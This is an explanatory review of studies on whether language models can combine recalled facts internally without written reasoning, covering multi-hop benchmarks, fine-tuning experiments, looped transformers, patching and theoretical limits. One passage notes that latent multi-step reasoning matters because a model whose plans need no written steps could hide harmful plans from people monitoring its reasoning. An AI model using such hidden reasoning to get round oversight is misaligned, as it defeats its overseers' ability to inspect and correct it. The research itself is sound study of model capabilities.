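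A sum can also be nearly right. When Gemini 3 Pro was asked to add six facts, its answer was within 10 of the correct total in 75% of cases, though the typical total was 288. A model could get that close by combining rough estimates. A rough estimate is of little use in a chain, because a model that arrives at atomic number 81 instead of 82 will look up the wrong element. Models may therefore be better at holding approximate intermediate results than their scores on chained questions suggest, but not precise enough to look up the next fact.

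Greenblatt compared adding several facts with following chains of the same number of hops. Models did better at adding, but by less than he had expected.

### Models from later in 2026

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, used 43 benchmarks across many kinds of task to measure how much models can do without written steps. The results are given as a time horizon, the time a person typically needs for tasks that a model gets right half the time. The horizon was about three minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019. Some of the benchmarks test factual recall, so the horizon partly measures memory.

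OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was far above that trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its time horizon without chain of thought at around 15 to 40 minutes and reports large gains on tasks that need several steps in sequence, including multi-hop lookups. The estimate is rough because the tests had become too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5.

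In September 2026, Rohan Subramani wrote 24 questions to test chains of facts and compared Astra with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model answered every question at least 20 times, and OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens for any answer. Astra never did worse than Sol.

In one group of questions, the model had to identify a city, find the inventor its airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element whose atomic number equals that count. Subramani made the chain of steps longer by describing the city less and less directly.

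| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| As above, but "the longest river flowing through Ulm" replaces the Danube | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| As above, but "the birth city of Albert Einstein" replaces Ulm | 20% | 0% | 20 |

A model could get these questions right by guessing, because most surnames have between four and ten letters, which leaves about seven likely elements. All four questions also have the same answer, so a model that tended to guess that element would have done well in every row. Sol's scores near zero are evidence against such a tendency, and so is Astra's fall to 20%. That fall is also striking because Astra can surely name Einstein's birthplace, so the extra hop was easy by itself but came on top of an already long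 chain.

Subramani estimates that Astra's limit is around four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. Asking each question 50 times gives a good measure of performance on that question, but 24 questions cover few kinds of chain, so the evidence is weaker than the number of attempts suggests. Subramani made up many of the questions, so Astra is unlikely to have been trained on those.

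The cause of the improvement is less clear. Subramani suspects looping, in which a model runs its input through the same layers more than once and so can retrieve facts stored in the early layers on a later pass. But Sebastian Raschka, writing the same month, called accounts of Astra's architecture rumours. Looping also isn't enough by itself. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, trained a looped transformer on invented facts, and it answered almost none of the two-hop questions whose bridge entity had been missing from its two-hop training examples.

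### Right answers with wrong parts

Models also sometimes answer the combined question correctly but get one of its parts wrong. These cases don't count towards the compositionality gap, but they are evidence about how the models reached their other right answers.

If a model misidentifies a book's author and uses that answer to find the author's birth year, it should give the wrong person's birth year. That year could still be correct if the two authors were born in the same year, but this should be rare. If the model often gives the correct year despite misidentifying the author, it probably has a route to the answer that doesn't go through the author.

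Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?*, tested three systems that answered questions from supplied Wikipedia paragraphs. Of the combined questions that each system got right, between 49.8% and 60.4% had at least one part that it got wrong. One question asked in what year Guns N' Roses performed a promotional song for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York detective. A system correctly answered 1999, but when asked for the film, it named *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*. The paragraph about the song contained the band's name close to the year, so a system could find the year by matching the name.

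Strict marking accounts for part of these figures. Tang and colleagues first required the exact wording, so "1986 to 2013" was wrong if the stored answer was "from 1986 to 2013". When they also accepted close matches, the rates fell but were still high, between 38% and 49% going by their published counts.

In the same data, two of the three systems also did better on whole questions than on the harder of the two parts, which a system that always chains can't do. One got 58.1% of the combined questions exactly right but only 49.3% of the second parts. Training on long questions may have left the systems less used to short ones, which could partly explain the gap, but the result is hard to reconcile with chaining.

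Two years later, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Zero-shot Multi-hop Reasoning in Generative Question Answering*, studied models that write their answers instead of selecting them from a passage. When a model got both parts of a question right, it got the combined question right 85% of the time from memory and 88% with relevant passages. When it got only the second part right, it still got the combined question right 46% of the time from memory and 75% with passages.

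Some of those cases look like shortcuts. One model answered that the Indianapolis Colts had won the 2006 NFC championship, an American football title that the Seattle Seahawks won, but it correctly named the Seahawks' stadium when asked where the winners play. In other cases, the model could still have taken both steps despite its error. To find which leader of France took office in a given period, a model first had to list the possible leaders. It left out François Hollande, which made the first step wrong, but the answer was Nicolas Sarkozy, whom it had listed.

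When a question comes with passages that contain the answer, a model can take another shortcut. If the question asks for a date and the passages contain only one, the model can copy it. *MoreHopQA* (Schnitzler, Ho and colleagues, 2024) tried to prevent this by adding a final step. For example, one question asks for the date three weeks after the birth of Louis XIV's father, a date that doesn't appear in the passages. GPT-4 answered both the full question and all of its parts correctly in only 38.7% of cases. A model could still take a shortcut, though, by picking out a likely date from the passages and adding three weeks to it.

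More recent evidence is less one-sided. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (Meng, Mohammed and Monz, 2026) gave models two documents per question, sometimes in different languages. It first excluded every question that the models could answer with one document missing, which removes many of the shortcuts that older systems used. Google's Gemma 3 27B still sometimes answered a question correctly despite getting part of it wrong. When everything was in English, it failed the first part but not the second in 7% of the questions it answered correctly. The figure was 33% for questions in Chinese with at least one document in another language.

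Random errors alone could produce the English figure. The model in the earlier example always chains and gets each hop right 90% of the time. If it is asked the two hops separately, it will fail the first and pass the second for 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of the combined questions it gets right. In those cases, it reasoned correctly on the combined question but made a mistake on the first hop when asked it separately.

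Such noise should affect both parts equally if they are equally difficult. Gemma failed only the second part in 2% of the English cases and 4% of the multilingual Chinese ones, much less often than it failed only the first. Either the first part is harder to answer on its own, or the combined answer depends less on it. Failures on only the first part rose from 16% with everything in Chinese to 33% with mixed languages. Translating a document shouldn't create new shortcuts, so the rise suggests that difficulty with the separate question is a large factor. A model might, for instance, identify the right person in a French document but give the name in a form that the marking rejects.

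Meng and colleagues also measured how much each document contributed to the right answer by removing text and recording how far the answer's probability fell. The document containing the bridge entity accounted for at least a third of the total contribution, and usually more when the model had failed the first part than when it had got everything right. Accuracy on the cases with a failed first part dropped sharply when they inserted other documents on similar topics. Gemma was evidently using the first document even when it couldn't say whom the document was about. It may have extracted enough to find the right passage in the second document without settling on a name, which would fall between clean chaining and a shortcut that ignores the first hop.

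Asking each part several times, in different wordings, would distinguish between some of these explanations. A mistake that appears once in five attempts is probably noise. If a model consistently names the Colts and still gives the Seahawks' stadium, it almost certainly didn't reach that answer by first identifying the Colts.

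## Why do newly taught facts often fail to combine?

Researchers can remove the remaining doubt about what a model has read by teaching it invented facts. Models can recall these facts perfectly and still be unable to combine them, though this depends heavily on where and how they learned each one.

### Russ, Hay and a city called Showing

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans taught four models about the characters of an imaginary saga. One character, Russ, is married to Hay, who was born in the city of Showing. The names are odd because each had to be a single token for Llama 3. The combined question asks for the birth city of Russ's spouse, so Hay is the bridge entity.

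There were 693 such triplets of two people and a city. For 450 "demonstrated" triplets, the training data contained the two separate facts and the combined question, answered once with written steps and once directly. For the other 243, the "undemonstrated" triplets, it contained only the separate facts. These tested whether practice at answering combined questions generalized to facts the models had only seen separately. Each question and answer was worded in 30 ways, for a total of 68,580 training examples.

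After training, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all knew the separate facts. They could also answer combined questions not demonstrated in training if they wrote out the steps, but all four did no better than chance when they had to answer directly.

Accuracy can miss partial learning, because a model may give the right city a somewhat higher probability without ranking it first. For the two open models, Balesni and colleagues therefore also measured the loss, which is high when a model gives the correct answer a low probability. When they paired each question with another couple's city instead, the loss was almost the same. The models evidently gave the right city no higher probability than a random one.

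The models succeeded when they wrote out their steps, which again rules out the explanations that they couldn't use the facts or misunderstood the questions. They had also practised answering directly on 450 triplets, so the format wasn't new to them, but they probably did well on those by memorising a city for each. Direct answers were at chance whether or not the training data included the combined questions. Practice on composed questions did help the models that Cheng and colleagues trained, but those models could write out their steps.

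### Two attempted repairs

The model may fail to combine two facts because it identifies Hay as Russ's spouse only after the layers that store Hay's birthplace have run. Balesni and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole explanation. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, the two facts would be in the right order about half of the time, so bad order alone would leave accuracy at about 50%, or higher if the model stored some facts in several places.

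The argument assumes that the layer where a model stores one fact is independent of the layer where it stores the other. But marriages and birthplaces are similar kinds of fact, and these models learned them in the same training run. If a model stores them all in the same narrow band of layers, it will almost always finish the first lookup too late to do the second, and this ordering problem alone could push accuracy close to zero.

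To test more directly whether the order of the facts across layers was the obstacle, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, in stages. The model learned the marriages while only layers 0 to 12 could change, then the birthplaces while only layers 12 to 24 could change, and then the combined questions while all layers could change. They went through the stages twice to limit forgetting. The loss on unseen combined questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance. Staged training also made the model worse at recalling the separate facts, and the last stage could have undone some of the ordering. Despite these flaws, the test gives good reason to think that something besides order kept the model from combining the facts.

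The other repair addressed the fact that ordinary training rewards only the final answer, whether the model memorised it or chained two lookups to reach it. The researchers added a term that rewards the model for representing the bridge entity:

total loss = ordinary loss + c × bridge loss.

The bridge loss uses the state at layer 10, at the end of the words that describe the bridge ("Russ's spouse"). It is low when that state points to Hay. One version of the loss used the logit lens to measure how strongly the state favoured the word "Hay". Another measured how similar the state was to the embedding of "Hay", the list of numbers that represents the word when it enters the first layer.

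Neither version improved the answers. The bridge loss fell to zero on the training questions but stayed high on the test questions, so the model had memorised which name to represent for each training question and hadn't learned to work out a new one. The experiment therefore can't show whether representing the bridge entity would have been enough to improve the answers. The researchers also point out that the added term didn't reward the model for using the bridge entity once it had represented it.

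### Putting the facts together

The models did better when the two facts were close together. In one version of the experiment, both facts about a triplet always appeared in the same training document, with the marriage first. Llama 3 8B could then answer some undemonstrated questions directly.

The model may not be chaining the two facts here. Balesni and colleagues suggest that if Russ, Hay and Showing always appear together, training can make "Russ" a direct cue for "Showing". They also put other text between the two facts. Remarks about the couple's heights and climbing trips made little difference. Facts about three other triplets lowered accuracy, and facts about ten others reduced it to chance, although the loss stayed slightly better than chance.

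A model that associated Russ with every city in the document, without chaining the facts, would show a similar decline, because each added city makes a guess less likely to be right. It would be right one time in four with three extra triplets and one time in eleven with ten. Accuracy would have to beat those rates to be good evidence of chaining, but the study compared it only with chance over all the test answers.

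The researchers also tested Llama 3 8B without any training, by putting the facts for the right triplet and ten others in the prompt in random order. The model again got some of the answers right. It didn't have to retrieve anything from its weights, since attention could bring the two facts together from different places in the text.

Results from other studies of facts in the prompt seem to conflict. Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop question correctly when Greenblatt supplied tables of facts and repeated them. The eight-billion-parameter transformers in *Physics of Language Models* answered only about 50% of questions correctly on the puzzle about people born in the same year, where guessing gives 33%. If a model guesses whenever it fails to follow the link, 50% means it followed the link on about a quarter of the questions (0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.5). Transformers with 1.3 billion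 and three billion parameters scored within five percentage points of guessing.

The transformers could rarely follow a link to the requested birth year, but when the prompt stated the year outright, all of them found it at least 99.5% of the time, even with 500 tokens of unrelated text mixed in. This suggests that the form of the question wasn't the problem. Using cities, colleges or full birth dates instead of years didn't help with the two-hop version.

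Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, got nearly the opposite result from three large open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron. They took chains of real facts, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, replaced the real names with invented ones so that the models could not answer from memory, and mixed in 16 decoy chains that used the same relations. With reasoning switched off, all three models correctly answered 100% of the two-hop questions and at least 94% of the three-hop ones. When the models had to recall the facts from memory, they correctly answered only 37% to 64% of the two-hop questions, although they had learned every fact involved.

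Differences in training probably explain most of the contrast. The *Physics* models had no training on questions or reasoning after pretraining on web text, and their prompts contained no worked examples. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same shape as the largest *Physics* model, on about 15 times as much text. The weak result is therefore better evidence about an early stage of training than about a limit of transformers. But the models in the two studies differ in size, data and later training, so we can't tell which matters most.

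The task also matters, even for large models. Detkov and colleagues also gave models a random network of 50 to 60 points as a list of connections. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron could name a neighbour of a given point 99% to 100% of the time, but could name a point exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. A chain of facts offers a single path, since a film has one director, for example, whereas each point in the network has about three neighbours. The model must also rule out any point directly connected to the starting point.

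A smaller model's accuracy also varied widely with the type of puzzle. When Yu and colleagues supplied the facts in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B scored 94% to 97% on chains of objects and their locations, 73% to 79% on family relations and 0% on chains of numerical offsets. It is therefore risky to generalise from any one puzzle, including the one about birth years.

### One new fact and one old one

In their last experiment, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B only the first hop. For example, it learned that Scala is the favourite programming language of an invented person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen. It could already have learned in pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala. The combined question asks who created Nadia's favourite language. This time the training included no combined questions.

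They repeated this with 17 sets of about 20 invented facts each. The model recalled over 99% of the new facts and answered about 65% of the questions about real things, such as who created Scala, but it answered about 20% of the combined questions directly.

The 65% is a fairer comparison for that 20%. If the model always combined its facts correctly, it would get about 64% of the combined questions right (0.99 × 0.65). It got a little under a third of that, which suggests a compositionality gap of roughly 70%, though this estimate uses averages rather than matched questions. Results also varied widely between kinds of question.

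Even so, 20% is strong evidence that the model can sometimes combine facts. No text had connected Nadia with Odersky, so the model couldn't have memorised the pair. Guessing common answers doesn't explain the result either. The researchers again compared the loss on the right answers with the loss on shuffled ones. Shuffling keeps common answers just as common, yet the model still gave the right answers clearly higher probability.

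The experiment with Russ and Hay is not enough to show that models can't chain facts internally at all. The same three researchers, who had called the failure "the two-hop curse" in the title of a 2024 paper, now warn against both spurious successes and spurious failures. In a spurious success, researchers credit a model with reasoning when it answered from memory or by a shortcut. A spurious failure occurs when an artificial set-up, unlike the way leading models are trained, hides an ability that they have. The researchers care whether models can chain facts internally because a model that had to write out even two-step reasoning would also have to write out any complicated harmful plan, and people monitoring its reasoning could then read it.

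### When an output has to serve as an input

Balesni and colleagues offer a hypothesis about why Hay fails as a bridge when Scala works. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, training shapes its internal states to produce the word "Hay". When it learns that Hay was born in Showing, it starts from the word "Hay" in its input. To answer the combined question in one forward pass, the model has to use the state produced by the first lookup to start the second. A state that is good for producing a name may not work for looking up facts about the person.

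This would explain why written steps help, since the model then reads the name as ordinary input. It would also explain why putting both facts in one document helps, since the model can then go from Russ to Showing without using Hay. It doesn't account for the success with Scala, which the researchers leave unexplained. Hay appears in only two facts, whereas "Scala" may have appeared often enough in pretraining, both as a word to predict and as a word to read, for the model to represent it in much the same way in both roles.

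*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) supports a narrower version of the hypothesis. In a typical test, a model learns that a real person is now a citizen of Japan and then has to name the head of state of that person's country. After ordinary fine-tuning, three models with seven or eight billion parameters recalled the new facts at least 97% of the time but answered only 30% of such questions correctly. They had answered 51% to 54% of the same kind of question correctly with the original facts.

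Shi then looked at the model's state at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge, such as "the country of citizenship of" followed by the person's name, and compared it with the state that the original model reaches after reading "This is about Japan". Fine-tuning had taught the model to output "Japan", but it hadn't brought the two states any closer together in the layers where the second lookup reads the bridge.

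Patching showed that this difference matters. When Shi put the "Japan" state in place of the bridge in Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose from between 21% and 28%, depending on how the model had learned the fact, to about 55%. Patching in the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The second lookup evidently still worked but had lacked a suitable input.

Shi also trained models to produce such states, by adding a loss term that pulls the bridge state towards the state the model has after reading the name. The next table gives the share of combined questions that models answered directly, using the half-invented facts about people like Nadia from the previous experiment.

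| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17% | 11% |
| With a reward for favouring the bridge's name (logit lens) | 22% | 20% |
| With a reward for resembling the name's embedding | 17% | 11% |
| With a reward for matching the state after reading the name | 49% | 41% |
| For comparison, the second hop alone | 67% | 66% |

A word enters the model as its embedding row, but matching that row didn't help at all. The second lookup seems to need a state in which earlier layers have already encoded that the text is about Scala. "Input" in the original hypothesis therefore has to mean what the later layers normally receive, not what enters the first layer.

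The repair copies the state the model has after reading the bridge entity's name, so the model must already have learned that entity well. All of Shi's bridge entities were real, so the results don't show that the method would work for Hay. They also don't explain how a model develops matching states without the repair.

### Facts that training never combined

Fine-tuning adds a few facts to a model that is already trained, which may be an unusual way to learn. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* reports experiments with small models trained from scratch on facts about 100,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy.

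The researchers split these people into two groups of 50,000 and kept all friendships and enmities within each group. The training text gave the separate facts about everybody. For the "composed" group, it also contained sentences that combined two facts. Nobody in the other group, the "held-out" group, appeared in such a sentence in any role. After pretraining, the models practised on questions about three quarters of the composed group. The table shows how often a model with 124 million parameters then correctly answered two-hop questions about the remaining quarter and about the held-out group.

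| Combined sentences in the training text | Composed group | Held-out group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford" | 2% | 2% |
| "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" | 54% | 1% |
| Both kinds, in prose and as structured data | 76% | 1% |

Poor recall doesn't explain the held-out group's results. The model correctly answered 97% of single-hop questions about this group when there were no combined sentences, and 82% in the last condition. When it had both hops right, it combined them 60% of the time for the composed group and never for the held-out group.

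The 76% is weaker evidence of combining facts than it seems, though, because the sentence about Marcus Halloway's friend and Ashford already answers the question of where his friend was born. If the training text included the combinations in the test, as the design suggests, the model could have stored each one as another fact about Marcus, without using what it had learned about Delia Crane. Accuracy on three-hop questions, whose answers no training sentence gave, stayed at 1% to 2% in every condition. The researchers also conclude that the combined sentences probably taught associations specific to each person rather than a reusable way of combining facts.

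Their other conclusion, that latent composition requires exposure to compositions in pretraining, seems too strong. Llama 3 8B got about a fifth of questions like the one about Nadia Hassan-Virtanen right, although she had never appeared in a composition. But only the first fact in that question was new. The second, that Odersky created Scala, had probably been the second half of many compositions in the pretraining text, whereas the birthplace of a held-out person had never been part of one. The small transformers of Zhang and colleagues fit this pattern too. They could eventually handle a first hop that had never been part of a composition in training, but not a second hop like that.

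This account also fits Russ and Hay, because no composition in training had used the birthplaces of the undemonstrated spouses. It suggests that knowing a lot about the bridge entity isn't enough. Each held-out person had six attributes and two relations, in five different wordings, and appeared both as a subject and as somebody's friend or enemy. But the evidence comes from small models and only two kinds of relation, and a larger model might need less.

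Shi reports an apparent exception. After ordinary fine-tuning, models answered 81% to 89% of combined questions correctly when the new fact was the last hop in the chain, such as a new head of state for Japan. But the same training left them with only 26% to 42% of their earlier correct answers about other subjects of the same relation. On questions where the new fact came first, 25% to 56% of their wrong answers repeated the newly taught word, such as "Japan" when the question asked for a head of state. Many of the successes on last-hop questions may therefore be spurious, because a model that repeats the newly taught word whenever a question looks similar will do very well when that word is the answer.

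## Does a failure mean that the operation is missing, or that it sits in the wrong layer?

When asked for one fact at a time, the models in the last section could recall nearly every fact that they failed to combine. They may still have been unable to do the same lookup as a second step, because a transformer runs its layers once, in order, and each layer has its own weights.

In the earlier example, a model looks up birth years in layers 10 to 15 but doesn't identify the book's author until layer 20, which is too late for the lookup. Attention doesn't solve this problem. In layer 20, a later position in the text can read what earlier positions had computed by the end of layer 19, but it can't pass what it finds back to layer 10.

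A model can therefore have every basic operation it needs and still show a large compositionality gap. Its birth-year lookup may be general, and the only problem may be that the model can't use it at a second depth in the network.

Training could provide that access by putting another copy of the birth years above layer 20. A researcher could instead feed the author's name back into an early layer, much as happens when the model writes the name. Or the layers could share their weights, so that the same lookup exists at two depths. Researchers have tried all three, and the successes and failures help show what the models were missing.

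### Feeding a late state into an early layer

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied six older open models from the Llama and Pythia families. A typical question was "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They dropped questions that a model could answer without the song or without the word "performer", which removes some shortcuts.

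"Hopping Too Late" used Patchscopes to find where each hop happens. This method copies an internal state into a separate prompt and has the model describe what the state represents. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity could first be recovered from the state at the word "Imagine" around layer 8, and the answer from the state at the end of the question around layer 17, on average over the questions the model got right. In the 80-layer Llama 3 70B, the averages were layers 27 and 31. The method is approximate, and it found the bridge entity at that word in 46% to 75% of the correctly answered questions, depending on the model.

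If models fail because the first hop finishes too late, the bridge entity should appear in a later layer when they fail than when they succeed. It appeared later in four of the six models, including three layers later in Llama 3 8B, but slightly earlier in the other two.

Biran and colleagues ran a more direct test, called "back-patching". They took the state at one position in a late layer, put it into an earlier layer at the same position, and let the model continue from there. This doesn't change the weights or tell the model the bridge entity. They tried it on questions that a model had answered wrongly despite getting each hop right separately. It corrected 32% to 66% of these answers, depending on the model and the position.

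The method counts a failure as repaired if any pair of layers leads to the right answer. A 32-layer model has almost 500 such pairs, and nobody knows in advance which will work, so these percentages are an upper limit. Some repairs may also be luck, and trying the same number of random disturbances would show how many. Back-patching also gives a model extra processing of every kind. At the end of the first hop, it worked best with states from the lower layers. Biran and colleagues interpret this as giving the model a better chance at the first hop, which is different from giving the second hop access to an early lookup. Still, when a repair isn't luck, the model's weights already contained everything it needed for the right answer.

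The bridge entity may also appear before the answer only in short chains. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four hops. They found the usual order with two hops. On four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, however, the final answer became readable at the end of the question around layer 4, while the first bridge entity became readable at the subject only between layers 5 and 6. They propose that models recall many related facts early and select among them later. Shortcuts could produce the same pattern, because the questions were selected only on whether the model got the full question and every hop right. Under either explanation, the model isn't running one lookup after another, and the order of its layers matters less.

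### A second copy of the facts

In large pretrained models, nobody knows which facts have a second copy in the later layers. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, controlled this by training small transformers from scratch on 40,000 invented facts, 20 for each of 2,000 entities. The training data also included composed examples built from 95% of the facts, while the other 5% appeared only on their own.

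After about 14,000 training steps, the eight-layer model got over 99% of its training examples right, but its accuracy on new combinations of the practised facts had never exceeded 9.2%. With about 50 times as much training, that accuracy approached 100%. Such a late jump from memorising to generalising is called grokking. On combinations of facts it had only seen alone, the model's accuracy stayed at zero, even after two million steps.

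In the trained model, the layers up to the fifth retrieved the bridge entity and the layers above retrieved the answer. Wang and colleagues explain the late jump by how much the model must store under each solution. With 7.2 composed examples for each practised fact, memorising everything means storing about 274,000 composed answers as well as the 40,000 facts. Chaining means storing at most 80,000 items, because it needs the facts in the lower layers and a second copy of some of them in the upper layers. Training gradually moves the model towards the smaller solution. But a second copy helps during training only if the fact serves as a second hop, so the facts that appeared only alone stay in the lower layers.

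The same kind of network did generalise to facts it had seen only in isolation when the task was to compare two entities, for example by age. Neither lookup in a comparison depends on the other, and the model did both at once in its lower layers, then compared the results in higher ones. It therefore needed only one copy of each fact. Since both tasks require two facts, this contrast is good evidence that the failure came from having to do one lookup after the other. It also fits Greenblatt's finding that large models add two recalled numbers much more reliably than they use such a sum to look up a third fact.

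In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) measured how the amount a transformer can learn grows with its size. The growth suggested that a model has to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions directly, but only once if it writes out the steps. But when they searched the models' internal states for the two copies, they found no evidence of them.

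### Which half of the question fails

Wang and colleagues tested the model on questions where both hops used facts it had seen only on their own, so the test couldn't show which hop caused the failure. In the eight-layer transformer study, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the same kind of world and tested the hops separately. The training examples that combined facts used 38,000 "practised" facts, and the other 2,000 facts appeared only on their own. Each hop can use either kind of fact, which gives four kinds of test question. The last column shows the version of the model in which the top four layers use the same weights as the bottom four.

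| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary model | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% | 100% |
| Seen only alone | Practised | Over 80% | 97% |
| Practised | Seen only alone | About 0% | 97% |
| Seen only alone | Seen only alone | About 0% | 84% |

(An appendix gives lower figures for the shared-weight model, about 80% in the second row and 60% in the last.)

So only the second fact needs to have been part of a composition in training. To explain the success in the second row, Zhang and colleagues looked at the state that represents the bridge entity after layer 5. They used abstract symbols, but in a real example, "the author of *Emma*" and "the sister of Cassandra Austen" would both lead to Jane Austen. If the model represents her the same way in both cases, a researcher can swap one state for the other and the second hop should still work.

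Early in training, such swaps mostly made the answer wrong. Swaps from other practised facts began to work as the model learned to answer new combinations of practised facts. Swaps from facts seen only alone began to work later, when the model also began to answer the questions in the second row correctly. Replacing the state with random noise lowered accuracy, so the model was using it. Swap success and accuracy rising together doesn't prove that one causes the other, but the explanation is plausible, because once every route to an entity ends in the same state, the upper layers don't need training on each particular route.

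The failures in the last two rows occur because seeing a fact alone, however often, does not train the upper layers to look it up. When the model answers a plain question, its lower layers find the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers only turn it into an output. Zhang and colleagues found that a linear formula could predict the final state from the layer-5 state almost perfectly for plain questions, but clearly less well for composed ones. They also found that blocking the upper three layers from reading the entity in a plain question hardly affected accuracy, while blocking the same layers from reading the bridge entity in a composed question reduced accuracy to almost zero.

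Zhang and colleagues first tried to supply the missing copy by training only the upper layers on the facts that had appeared only on their own in training. They presented each fact as a pair of internal states instead of words. Accuracy on the last two kinds of question rose substantially, although this extra training contained no composed questions. The model could already chain facts and had lacked only a second copy of these facts in a form its upper layers could use.

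The results depended on the form in which the upper layers received the facts. Another version fed them the facts' embeddings instead of internal states. The model answered nearly 100% of questions in the third row correctly, but its accuracy in the second row fell to about 6%. When both facts had appeared only on their own, its accuracy was about 4%.

Sharing weights between the bottom and top halves avoids the need for a second copy and pushes the model to represent an entity the same way in both. Zhang and colleagues compared the bridge state after layer 5 with the state after layer 1 when the model reads the entity's name. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the similarity was 0.81 with shared weights and about 0 without.

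The method also worked on real facts from Wikidata, a public database, with accuracies of 79% in the third row and 66% in the last. But Zhang and colleagues picked an unusually well-connected part of the database to again give the model 7.2 composed examples per practised fact. One widely used set of two-hop questions has only about 0.5 per fact.

### When the fact is within reach and the model still fails

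A looped transformer has every fact available again on its second pass. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a two-pass model on facts about two separate groups of 500 entities. The composed training examples covered only the first group. The model recalled every fact after one pass, but it correctly answered only 71.1% of new composed questions about the first group and 8.3% about the second.

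After the first pass, the state where the bridge entity belonged gave the correct name a probability of almost exactly 1 for both groups, so identifying the bridge entity wasn't the problem. The second pass then ran the same layers that stored the next fact, but the model usually failed to retrieve it. Fu and colleagues noticed that the bridge state only loosely resembled the name's embedding, which is what the first layer normally receives. So between the passes they mixed in the embedding of whichever name the state gave the highest probability. With one part embedding to nine parts original state, accuracy on the second group rose to 25.9%. With about equal parts, it approached 100%, without any further training.

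This model's failure rate was over 90% because the state was in a form that the second lookup couldn't use. No fact or bridge entity was missing, and no lookup was in the wrong layer.

This is consistent with Shi's experiments on pretrained models, where training bridge states to resemble embeddings didn't help. In a looped model, the second lookup starts at the first layer, which normally receives embeddings, whereas in an ordinary transformer it starts in a middle layer, which normally receives states that earlier layers have already processed. Both results suggest that a lookup needs the kind of input it normally gets. This may also be why the attempt in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* to store facts in the right order of layers failed.

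Zhang and Chen also tested whether form matters. They built looped transformers that pass the bridge entity to the second pass as an embedding. When training rewarded only the final answers, one version correctly answered about 99% of composed questions about entities that had never appeared in a composed example. When they passed on the raw internal state instead, that state still identified the right bridge entity at least 99.9% of the time, but accuracy never rose above about 3%.

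Language models, however, learn to predict every word of their training text, not only the answers. When trained this way, the same version reached an average peak of 78% and then declined to 49%. It could still recall all the single facts and nearly always found the bridge entity, but it increasingly failed to retrieve the answer in the second hop. Zhang and Chen traced part of the decline to predicting the other words in the composed sentences, but they don't know how this damages the second hop. A model can therefore learn to reuse a lookup and later stop doing so, even while it still remembers all the facts.

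The amount of practice also matters. Plain looping or weight-sharing worked in the studies with at least 7.2 composed examples per practised fact, and did badly in the two studies with about two examples per fact. With enough practice, more passes also allow longer chains. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), a looped model took a long time to learn chains of up to four hops, then learned chains of up to 19 with little further training. But more passes didn't always help.

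None of this seems to come from storing more facts. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) compared models with the same number of weights and found that running the layers four times left the amount of stored knowledge almost unchanged, so the extra passes mainly change how a model can use the facts it stores.

### What have mathematicians proved?

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved that a single transformer layer can't reliably compose two functions if they are large enough. In their set-up, the prompt lists everybody's mother, then everybody's profession, and ends with a question about the profession of John's mother.

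The proof imagines three people. Grace knows the mothers, Faye knows the professions, and Xavier has the question. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message but can't talk to each other. Faye doesn't know whose profession Xavier will need, so unless her message encodes the whole list, there will be some question he can't answer. In a single layer, the position that has to produce the answer is like Xavier. It receives a blend of information from the rest of the prompt through H attention heads. Each head delivers d numbers and one more that sets their scale, all with p bits of precision. The list of professions can therefore contribute at most H(d+1)p bits. Writing out a list for n people, with n possible professions, takes n log₂ n bits. So the layer must make mistakes whenever

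H(d+1)p < n log₂ n.

For a layer with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits of precision, the left side of the inequality is about 66,000, so the limit applies from roughly 5,300 people upward. For randomly filled lists of 10,000 people, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 17%.

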